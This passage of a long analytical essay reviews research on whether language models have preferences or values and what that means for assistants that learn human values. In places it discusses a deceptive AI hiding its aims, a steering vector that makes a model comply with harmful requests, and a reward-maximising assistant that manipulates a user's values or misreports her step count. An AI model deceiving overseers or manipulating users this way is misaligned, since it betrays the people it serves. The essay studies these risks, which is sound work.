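He makes an exception for deception, where an AI behaves well while secretly pursuing something else. Researchers then can't rely on watching the system and have to take it apart and test the pieces. He argues that a deceptive AI must contain a value function that scores situations by its hidden values. This doesn't quite follow, because a network might simply have learned when to behave well, much as AlphaGo's policy network can play strong moves without searching ahead. But the exception matters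 for the wider dispute because, although a behaviourist can say that an honest and a deceptive system differ in what they would do later, researchers have to look inside the systems to find this out in advance.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events. Examples include receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid striking the Earth. The model had to say which it preferred by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers put each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that

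P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time.

If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a circle, like the car buyer's preferences. In the largest models, the chance of a circle was below 1 per cent. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices better, and these models valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

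Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The good fit of a utility function to the models' choices can't establish this alone, because a representation theorem guarantees such a function for any sufficiently consistent chooser, including a stored table. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the network uses it. If a network represents what an asteroid impact is, it probably contains enough information to predict what a helpful assistant would say about one.

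The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. To calculate exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from a given country,

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

and concluded that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The size of such a ratio depends heavily on how little the model responds to numbers. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries, so that saving ten times as many people adds only 0.46 to the utility. If *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States, the exchange rate is ten to one. Yet with variances of 0.5, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life only 68 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild tendency can turn into an alarming ratio.

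### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o for 11 countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one side, it rated some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

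Khan and colleagues conclude that language models largely construct their answers in response to the question. They gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose citizens had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also had models compare cover letters that differed in cultural tone, and the models favoured a different tone when asked to give reasons before rating the letters.

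By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, added typing errors or put a long software log before the questions. These results conflict less with those of Khan's team than they seem to. Mazeika's team varied the wording but always forced a choice between two options, and averaged over their order, while Khan's team varied which answers the model could give.

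GPT-4o's forced answers suggest some leaning, despite its neutral answers. Without a leaning, averaging over both orders should have put every country at the same level, and it didn't. A mentalist can say that the model leans slightly one way but has also learned that an assistant should value all lives equally, and that the scale determines which of the two shows in its answers. A behaviourist would record two dispositions, one for each scale. Neither can say that GPT-4o simply values Japanese lives more, because it doesn't act on that value when given another option.

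*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines the same problem for stated preferences (what a model endorses in the abstract) and revealed preferences (what it picks in a concrete scenario). When models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, their remaining answers agreed much better with their forced choices in the scenarios. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many repeatedly answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Any single measure of agreement between stated and revealed preferences therefore depends partly on which answers the researchers allowed.

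### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these studies, the model's choice has no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, compares the principles that models state with what they decide in detailed scenarios. In one comparison, a model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then reads that it controls a trolley and must decide. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the second question is just as hypothetical as the first. They made 20 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, carry out the tasks the models chose.

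In one experiment, a model could do a short or a doubled version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The researchers wrote the other 20 by working backwards from what models produce when told to write about anything they like, mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model favoured these 20 questions over all other kinds. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

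The argument that these are revealed preferences comes from experimental economics, where people choose more carefully if they will receive what they choose. It assumes that the chooser cares about the outcome, which is the question at issue for language models. Sorting 160 words, for instance, does not tire a network. The experiments do show stable dispositions to choose, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by preferences, and Guala would agree with them. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. If a preference were a state that motivates behaviour in general, we would expect it to motivate effort as well as choice.

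More capable models again made fewer circular choices between questions (r = −0.67). Six of the 20 models strongly tended to pick the first or the second option whatever it was, and without them the correlation weakened to −0.60. For a third set of tasks, taken from real occupations, circular choices had no clear relation with capability once models with this tendency were excluded. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such position-based choices as expressing indifference, because counting them as ties improves predictions of a model's other choices. Wang and colleagues keep them in the analysis and call the result incoherent whatever its cause. Estimates of how consistent models are depend partly on how these choices are treated.

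The aversion to tedium may also count against another of Millidge's claims, that the network that scores an AI's behaviour during training essentially defines what the AI wants. Assistants avoid dull work when they can, though developers presumably reward them for doing it. If so, the reward function is a poor guide to these preferences, as it could be for Armstrong's version of the blue-shooting robot. But Wang's team could only guess what the developers had rewarded, and had no access to the models from before the final stages of training.

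### A direction that changes choices

A stronger test of mentalism is to find an internal state and change it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with two models whose internals are public, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first calculated utilities for thousands of tasks from the models' choices between pairs. Then they fitted a probe,

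û = w · x + b,

where x is a long list of numbers describing the network's activity just after it has read a task, and û is the estimated utility. They call the list of weights w the preference vector. On tasks the probe had never seen, its estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A similar probe that used only a separate program's summary of each task's text did worse, so the topic of the task doesn't explain everything.

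The researchers also told the models to play an evil character. Normally, the Gemma probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics. With the evil character, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than the harmless ones. The probe based on text alone still scored the harmful tasks lower.

Finally, they added a multiple of w to Gemma's activity while it processed one of two tasks, and subtracted the same multiple while it processed the other. Varying the multiple moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task between about 1 and 99 per cent. Adding a random list of numbers of the same size had no effect. This result is easier to interpret than the electrical stimulation of monkeys, where the current reached cells for both juices. The Gemma result counts against the view that the model's preferences are only patterns in its choices. However, the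 same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

It is less clear what the vector represents. The vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and adding it can make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. That would fit a broad signal of approval better than a specific preference for tasks. Gilg and colleagues don't claim that it is the only direction that tracks preferences, and they found others.

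The vector marks whatever the current character favours rather than a lasting set of values, and the researchers found no clear sign of one set of preferences behind all the characters. Gemma therefore seems to have something like the momentary signal that neuroscientists look for in monkeys, while the ranking comes from the character it is playing. A character is a model of an agent, which the network uses to work out what such an agent would do. The character's preferences are variables in that model, as in the model-based account, but they also cause Gemma's choices, as mentalists require. Gemma differs in this respect from the blue-shooting robot, whose self-model was separate from its laser.

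Probes can also mislead. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, asked whether one could tell from a network's activity which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported that a linear probe was right 84.5 per cent of the time. With better controls, on the same model and data, the figure fell to about 61 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Kirin also points out that a linear probe can't show whether a network values each option separately or only compares them, since

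w · (x − y) = w · x − w · y.

The left side scores a difference and the right side subtracts two values, but the results are always equal. The dispute between theories of value and theories of comparison in the brain would therefore be just as hard to settle this way in a network.

Millidge hoped to find a deceptive AI's hidden values by looking inside it. Researchers retrained a version of Qwen to be sadistic, and a probe fitted to the ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about the retrained version's preferences. Someone who knows only how a system represents its usual preferences may therefore miss others.

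### Planted preferences

Studies of human self-knowledge have to estimate people's real preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tried to plant preferences in two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 buyers with familiar names, each choosing between items of one kind, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. They gave each buyer random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the buyer always chose the option with the higher weighted total. They trained the models on 50 choices by each buyer but never showed them the weights.

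The models then made 50 new choices on behalf of each buyer. The weights that best explained these choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They later trained the models on correct reports for half the buyers and tested them on the other half. They also tested buyers who had not appeared in any of the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom the models had to rely on their own ideas of what the buyer would want.

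| What the model reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, without having learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new buyers, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights for new buyers, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The numbers are correlations between the weights the models reported and those that explained their choices. Plunkett and colleagues compare the highest with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an average of each person's own correlation, while the models' figures combine the weights of all 100 buyers.

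Plunkett's team adapted this method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have broad tendencies. A model trained to make risky choices could describe itself as risk-seeking without any hint in the conversation.

### Inner access or inference

These results rule out the simplest form of Bem's theory for language models. GPT-4o couldn't have worked out its weights by looking back at its choices, because it never made choices and reported its weights in the same conversation. The reports also can't come from common sense, because the weights were random and the untrained models' guesses barely predicted them.

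The models' accurate reports could still come from another kind of inference. The training examples described what Macbeth would choose, and a human reader of 50 such choices might conclude that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The network could have learned this about Macbeth during training and then used it both to choose and to report. In that case, its accurate reports would reflect what it had learned about a character, as an observer's would. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspect. They suggest that training on choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions without introspecting. The improvement for buyers who were not in the training is harder to explain this way, though some of it may come from practice in using the scale.

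The experiment also does not show that the planted weights exist inside the network, for example as a stored number for ceiling height. The researchers planted choices and measured the learned weights from further choices. A behaviourist can therefore say that training produced two matching patterns, one in the network's choices and one in its reports. A mentalist would explain the match by a common inner cause. One could test this by looking for an internal state that represents the weight of ceiling height, altering it, and seeing whether the choices and the reports both change.

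*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, compares self-knowledge with an observer's knowledge more directly. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data to predict the same features of the first models' answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other models did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself changed too. They conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

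This access may be quite limited. Plunkett's team notes that a model could work out what it would answer and then describe that answer, in which case it would know what it was going to do but not why. Together, the two studies provide good evidence that models can know more about their outputs than an observer with the same data, and weaker evidence that they have inner access to the reasons. The experiments with planted weights used models from 2024, and newer ones may give different figures.

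### Quasi-desires

Some philosophers think researchers can describe what a language model wants without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems, like people, are best explained in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. He proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a record of a system's attitudes as they change.

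In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who desires it. Interpretivists use the same definition for belief itself, holding that having a belief simply consists in being interpretable in this way. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers explains that interpretivists offer the definition as a theory of what beliefs are, whereas he only stipulates what his new word means.

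By this definition, a model that keeps choosing the shorter list of Roman numerals may have a quasi-desire to avoid tedious work. Behaviourists, mentalists and model-based theorists could all agree to that, so the term is convenient but can't be used to decide between their accounts. The problem of the rating scales also remains. An interpreter who sees only GPT-4o's forced choices will ascribe to it a quasi-desire to save Japanese lives first, while one who sees only its neutral answers won't. Interpreters need a rule for combining the evidence, and if two interpretations fit all of it equally well, there may be no single list of quasi-desires to log.

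Chalmers thinks that quasi-desires belong to a virtual entity that lasts as long as one conversation's memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. This fits the results on characters rather well. The helpful assistant and the evil character run on the same network but rank tasks differently, so it makes more sense to ascribe a ranking to each character than to Gemma as a whole.

Other philosophers ascribe a desire to a system only if it has an internal representation as well as suitable behaviour. Friedman and Duede discuss this approach in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* and argue that researchers still need behavioural evidence to interpret what they find inside. The preference vector, for example, is a list of numbers, and the reason to connect it with preferences is that it predicts and changes what Gemma chooses.

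### What does not carry over to people

Language models learn from text in which people often say what they want and why. A model may choose consistently because that text describes consistent choosers, or because developers trained it to be a predictable assistant. Low rates of circular choices in large models are therefore not evidence that human values form a consistent ranking. Wang's team didn't give its tasks to people, so its results can't show whether humans are more or less consistent than the models on these tasks.

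The results on characters don't transfer to people either. One sentence of instructions can reverse which tasks Gemma favours, but nobody becomes cruel because a stranger asks them to play a villain. An actor who plays one still has his own preferences. So the failure to find a single set of preferences behind Gemma's characters is no reason to think that people lack one.

People also have bodies that need salt, sleep and company, and they receive rewards throughout their lives. A language model typically gets its rewards during training, and its connections then stay fixed while people use it. So experiments on such models can't test Wentworth and Lorell's proposal that a person learns her values from pleasure and disgust, or Byrnes's that a toddler discovers wanting by watching her own plans. They also can't show that human self-reports work like Macbeth's, because a person remembers many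 of her choices and feels something while making them, whereas GPT-4o acquired Macbeth's tastes from 50 written examples.

The experiments can refute claims about what must be true of any agent. For example, Plunkett's models would be a counterexample to the claim that a system can report its preferences accurately only after watching itself choose, whichever account is right about people.

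## What follows for AI systems that learn human values

An AI assistant that learns its user's values has to treat some of the user's words and actions as evidence and discount the rest. Suppose Joan tells her assistant that she values fitness. On thirty evenings the assistant stays silent, and she goes to the gym on three of them. On ten others it reminds her, and she goes on six of them, grumbling at first and glad afterwards. Whether the assistant should remind her tomorrow evening depends partly on what kind of thing her value is.

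A behaviourist would have the assistant aim at the pattern in Joan's choices. A crude version of this assistant would predict that she will stay at home and suggest a film. A better one would take into account that she goes on 10 per cent of evenings without a reminder and 60 per cent with one, but these figures don't settle whether it should remind her. The behaviourist can get an answer by letting Joan choose whether to switch reminders on or off.

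A mentalist would look for the inner state behind Joan's behaviour, and might suppose that she has a lasting wish to be fit and that tiredness keeps her from acting on it. But she may equally have a lasting wish to rest, and feel glad after exercising only because the assistant praises her. As Armstrong and Mindermann proved, the designer can't tell from her behaviour which evenings are the mistakes, so has to add an assumption, for example that how she feels after exercising counts for more than how she feels on the sofa.

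On the model-based account, "I value fitness" is a variable in Joan's model of herself, and the assistant could aim for whatever she wants according to that model, but the model may be wrong. The blue-shooting robot's side module would have asked an assistant to remove the lens from the camera, although the program had no goal involving blue. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, where rewards are evidence about values, Joan's statement is an estimate that she and the assistant can both correct, and her gladness is evidence for it. Here, all three assistants would probably send the reminder.

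### The pointers problem

Each of these assistants also has to know what Joan means by fitness. She may picture a body that burns fat and sweats out toxins. The assistant's model of the body contains oxygen uptake and muscle mass, but perhaps nothing that matches her idea of toxins. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that this difficulty is general. People value things like trees, cars and the happiness of others, which are latent variables in their models of the world. By a person's own beliefs, the expected utility of an action *a* is therefore

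E[u(Z) | *a*],

where Z stands for the latent variables in her model. A system built to help her has to find out what Z corresponds to in the world.

Some of these variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy and doesn't just want to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. Trees are an easier case, because even an alien with a very different model of the world would notice that the same pattern occurs in many places.

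Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures rarely show it. She ranks the few worlds where she sees mass graves low, so the AI may learn that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Joan's assistant could similarly please her by exaggerating her step count.

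The AI could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she may be unable to predict their consequences. Some actions may not fit her model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted anyone's model in the Middle Ages. The AI also can't learn from her choices how much she cares about people whose lives she can't affect.

An AI that relies on the person's model will repeat her mistakes about the world, but if it relies on its own model, the things she values may not appear in it. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, except for systems that purely imitate people.

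One reader thought there was no single correct way to describe what a person values, just as there is no single correct approximation of π. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer and 355/113 closer still, and the best choice depends on what it is used for. Wentworth replied that one can also describe a robot at many levels, such as circuits or software, but "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" still refers to one thing. It does so because someone wrote that function, and mentalists and model-based theorists disagree about whether people contain anything comparable.

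The pointers problem arises on all three accounts. A mentalist has to say what a desire is about, which was hard even in the case of Wei Dai's robot with its world of coloured cells. A behaviourist has to describe options as the chooser sees them. The model-based account adds the complication that Joan may be wrong about herself as well as about her body.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values also lie in how people divide up their options. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household and now rejects the dietary laws. Masha still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy, which can lead to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former life. This could also be a leftover habit. Either way, an assistant that sorted Masha's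 options by calories and price could change what she eats without changing any value she would report.

### What preferences leave out

Most alignment methods try to learn people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues that it loses the content of people's values, because a preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose Joan and her neighbour Carol both prefer an hour at the gym to a film, Joan for her health and Carol because her friends go. If the gym closes and offers exercise videos instead, Joan will probably accept them and Carol won't. To predict this, an assistant needs concepts such as health and friendship, which both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these concepts "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as "better".

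Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs these judgements against one another where she can, and then decides. As an example of when she can't weigh them, they describe someone who can stay in a democracy and risk poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she considered the two equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would persuade her to move. If it doesn't, her preferences have a gap that no single utility function can represent. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites a 2019 study in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

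Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles and treat preferences only as evidence. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A good general assistant admits it may not know what the user wants, and doesn't claim to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its norms. Zhi-Xuan's team expects this to be easier than combining everyone's preferences, because people can agree on rules without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. For Joan, the norms might allow reminders she has asked for but forbid shaming her.

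In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this already trains models on norms, even if developers describe it differently, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally want it. *Against Coercion* (2026) objects that RLHF doesn't train models on principled standards, because raters are rarely experts in ethics and simply pick the "better" of two complex answers, so models learn to sound confident and format their answers well. Both points could be true, since raters may apply a sensible norm badly.

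*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the ratings are a snapshot, while users and the world keep changing. This is as much a problem for a model trained on norms as for one trained on preferences.

Other critics focus on the negotiation. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but warns that people with harmful values may agree on harmful norms. It calls for an objective minimum standard that no preference can override, though someone would still have to decide what that standard is. Negotiating everything would also be difficult in practice, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that, when time and computation are limited, AI systems approximate what people would agree to. However, it assumes that an agreement should maximise mutual benefit, measured by people's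 preferences or welfare, so preferences may still help to determine the norms that were supposed to replace them.

Role-based norms also don't specify what a particular user values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. For example, an assistant that follows a norm of respecting Joan's values has to find out whether fitness is one of them.

### How alignment researchers define values

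*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google Research and several other institutions, examines what researchers mean by "values". The review started with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and the 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. It excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing, leaving 94.

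They read these papers themselves and answered the same questions about each, such as whether it defines value, describes one value or many, treats values as measurable, and relies on utility theory. They added the question about defining value only after a first reading, because so few papers defined it. They also added a question about whether the researchers had consulted people, because many had used language models as substitutes.

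Most of the 94 papers don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. This reliance is partly a result of how the reviewers chose the papers, since researchers who cite work on human feedback are likely to use preference data. A sample that started from research on machine ethics might look different. But the choice of papers doesn't explain why so many papers about value alignment don't define values.

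Some researchers think the vagueness is useful. A LessWrong post, *Don’t use the phrase “human values”*, objects that the phrase blurs the difference between what people want and what is morally good, and doesn't specify which people it refers to. Wentworth replied in *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (2025). He finds that newcomers to alignment immediately argue about which values an AI should have, when he thinks the real difficulty is understanding how minds work and how to point one at any target. A vague term lets people imagine whatever target they like and work on that difficulty. He also uses "values" as a placeholder for something in people that he can't yet define, but that is distinct from their preferences, goals, morals and emotions.

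Most of the papers in the review use preferences in place of values without arguing that they are the same. The placeholder argument doesn't justify this, because Wentworth uses the word "values" to mean something other than preferences.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt his other argument. It points out that technical work towards one ideal of alignment can set back progress towards another. For example, developers who want the assistant to predict Joan's choices as well as possible might let it test many kinds of message on her, while developers who want to limit its influence would forbid most of them. Wentworth could still say that both groups need to know how to give a system any definite goal, but they can't leave the target vague once they have to decide what the assistant may do.

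### When an assistant changes the values it learns

If people hold some values partly because they describe themselves as holding them, an assistant that changes how a user describes herself can also change the standard by which she judges the assistant. In the Swedish election study, giving voters false feedback about their own answers made some of them willing to consider the other side. An assistant may talk to its user every day. Suppose Joan's assistant keeps telling her that she is someone who needs quiet evenings. She may come to believe it, stop mentioning fitness, and give the assistant high ratings for its film suggestions.

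This could happen without anyone planning it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system that receives a reward R(*s*, *c*), which depends on the state of the world *s* and the user's current instructions *c*. If the system maximises the total over time,

U = Σ R(*s*_t, *c*_t),

it has a reason to influence the instructions. Suppose requests for films earn it 0.9 on average, but requests for help with exercise earn only 0.6, because Joan often fails to go. The assistant then does better if she asks for films. Zhi-Xuan's team suggests building systems that treat different sequences of instructions as incomparable, so that they have no reason to steer the user towards one of them. They say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

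*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a framework by Micah Carroll and colleagues for rewards that change and that an AI system can influence. The framework treats the user's current values as part of the situation, so an action can change both the world and the standard for judging it. The invented scores below illustrate this by comparing how Joan would judge three policies with her present values and with those she would have if she came to care mainly about comfort.

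| What the assistant does | Score by her present values | Score by comfort-loving values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 |
| Encourages the gym | 6 | 4 |
| Encourages evenings at home | 2 | 9 |

Suppose that encouraging evenings at home would change her values, but encouraging the gym or doing nothing would not. An assistant that maximises the score she will give it afterwards will encourage evenings at home, because the expected score is 9, compared with 6 for encouraging the gym and 3 for doing nothing. An assistant that goes by her present values will encourage the gym.

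Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values under consideration. In this example, the rule forbids both kinds of encouragement. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing. They also report Carroll's finding that existing methods already favour values from particular times. Learning from demonstrations favours early values, RLHF favours later ones, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people at the moment.

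Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. The system tries to improve the user's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, under several constraints. It should avoid creating conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, and she should be able to endorse the result in hindsight. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It also has a limited budget of influence,

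Σ d(θ_t, θ⁰_t) ≤ B.

Here θ_t is the values she is expected to have at time *t*, θ⁰_t is the values she would be expected to have under a comparison policy, and d is the distance between them. There is also a limit on the distance at any one time.

Some of these constraints work badly alone. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the values the person holds at the end, so a Joan who had come to love comfort would approve of the evenings that changed her. The budget could prevent this, but it counts a lasting change again at every step, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts a hundred weeks uses as much as a shift of 1 that lasts ten. It would also restrict an assistant that taught Joan to enjoy exercise for the rest of her life, unless the comparison were with something like a human trainer. Kanwal and Tran say the right comparison depends on the context, and comparing with no intervention is inadequate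 in cases like addiction. They present the scheme as a sketch, report no experiments, and leave open how to measure a person's values.

It is also unclear how strongly AI systems change what people care about. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. But the changes were tiny, and a change in the mood of someone's posts does not show that their values changed.

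The three accounts interpret such influence differently. A mentalist can say that Joan still wishes to be fit and that the assistant has only given her a false belief about herself. If she still felt glad after exercise, that would support this interpretation. A behaviourist sees that her choices have changed, and can call this unwelcome only if she would have chosen not to be influenced. On the model-based account, her self-model helps to make something her value, so there may be no original wish left to recover, and designers have to decide which changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say there is no obvious way to decide this.

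### Combining partial preferences

Since behaviour can't supply the assumptions needed to infer values, Stuart Armstrong wants researchers to choose those assumptions openly. His 2019 research agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their mental models between situations that differ in only a few respects. For example, Joan imagines being out of breath on the stairs and dislikes the idea, but she also dislikes the idea of a cold walk to the gym. An AI system would collect many such comparisons, partly by asking about brief hypothetical cases, then put them on a common scale and combine them into a utility function. How much each preference counts would also depend on what Joan wants her preferences to be.

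Suppose fitness counts 5 in favour of Joan going to the gym and effort counts 6 against it. The total is −1, so the assistant should not remind her to go. If Joan wishes that effort mattered only half as much to her, and the assistant fully respects that wish, the total becomes 5 − 3 = 2 and it should remind her. The answer depends on how much authority the designer gives this wish and how they put fitness and effort on the same scale. Armstrong aims for a result good enough to avoid disasters, and doesn't claim there is one correct way to make these choices.

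Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that some values have no common scale. They also propose interpreting behaviour under a different assumption, that people make rational use of limited time and memory. They think this may be enough to tell goals from mistakes, though this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour either.

Armstrong's programme fits the model-based account well, because it builds a utility function from parts of a person's models without requiring that the function already existed in her head. A mentalist could follow the same procedure but regard the result as an estimate of something already there.

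### Where the choice of account matters

The choice of account often makes no difference. If Joan has asked for a reminder on Tuesdays, goes when she gets it and is glad afterwards, the assistant should send it under all three accounts. None of them gives the assistant a good reason to lie about her step count, since false beliefs make her choices, statements and feelings less informative. Developers could also adopt many norms for a good assistant, such as stopping when the user says so, without deciding what values are.

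The recommendations differ when the evidence conflicts. Suppose that a year later Joan still says she values fitness, but she has switched off the reminders and no longer enjoys the gym. A behaviourist's assistant would stop mentioning fitness. A mentalist's would look for something, such as depression or a sore knee, that might be hiding a lasting wish to be fit. An assistant built on the model-based account would consider that her self-description may be out of date and ask her about it.

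They also differ about options she has never considered. Suppose a pill provided all the physical benefits of exercise without the effort. Joan's past choices would give little evidence about whether she should take it. A mentalist would expect her wish to be fit to favour an answer already, which careful questions could uncover. A model-based theorist would allow that she has never separated the effort from the result in her idea of fitness, so she may have no answer until someone asks. The wording of the question could then influence what she comes to want, so the assistant should ask in several ways before it orders the pills.
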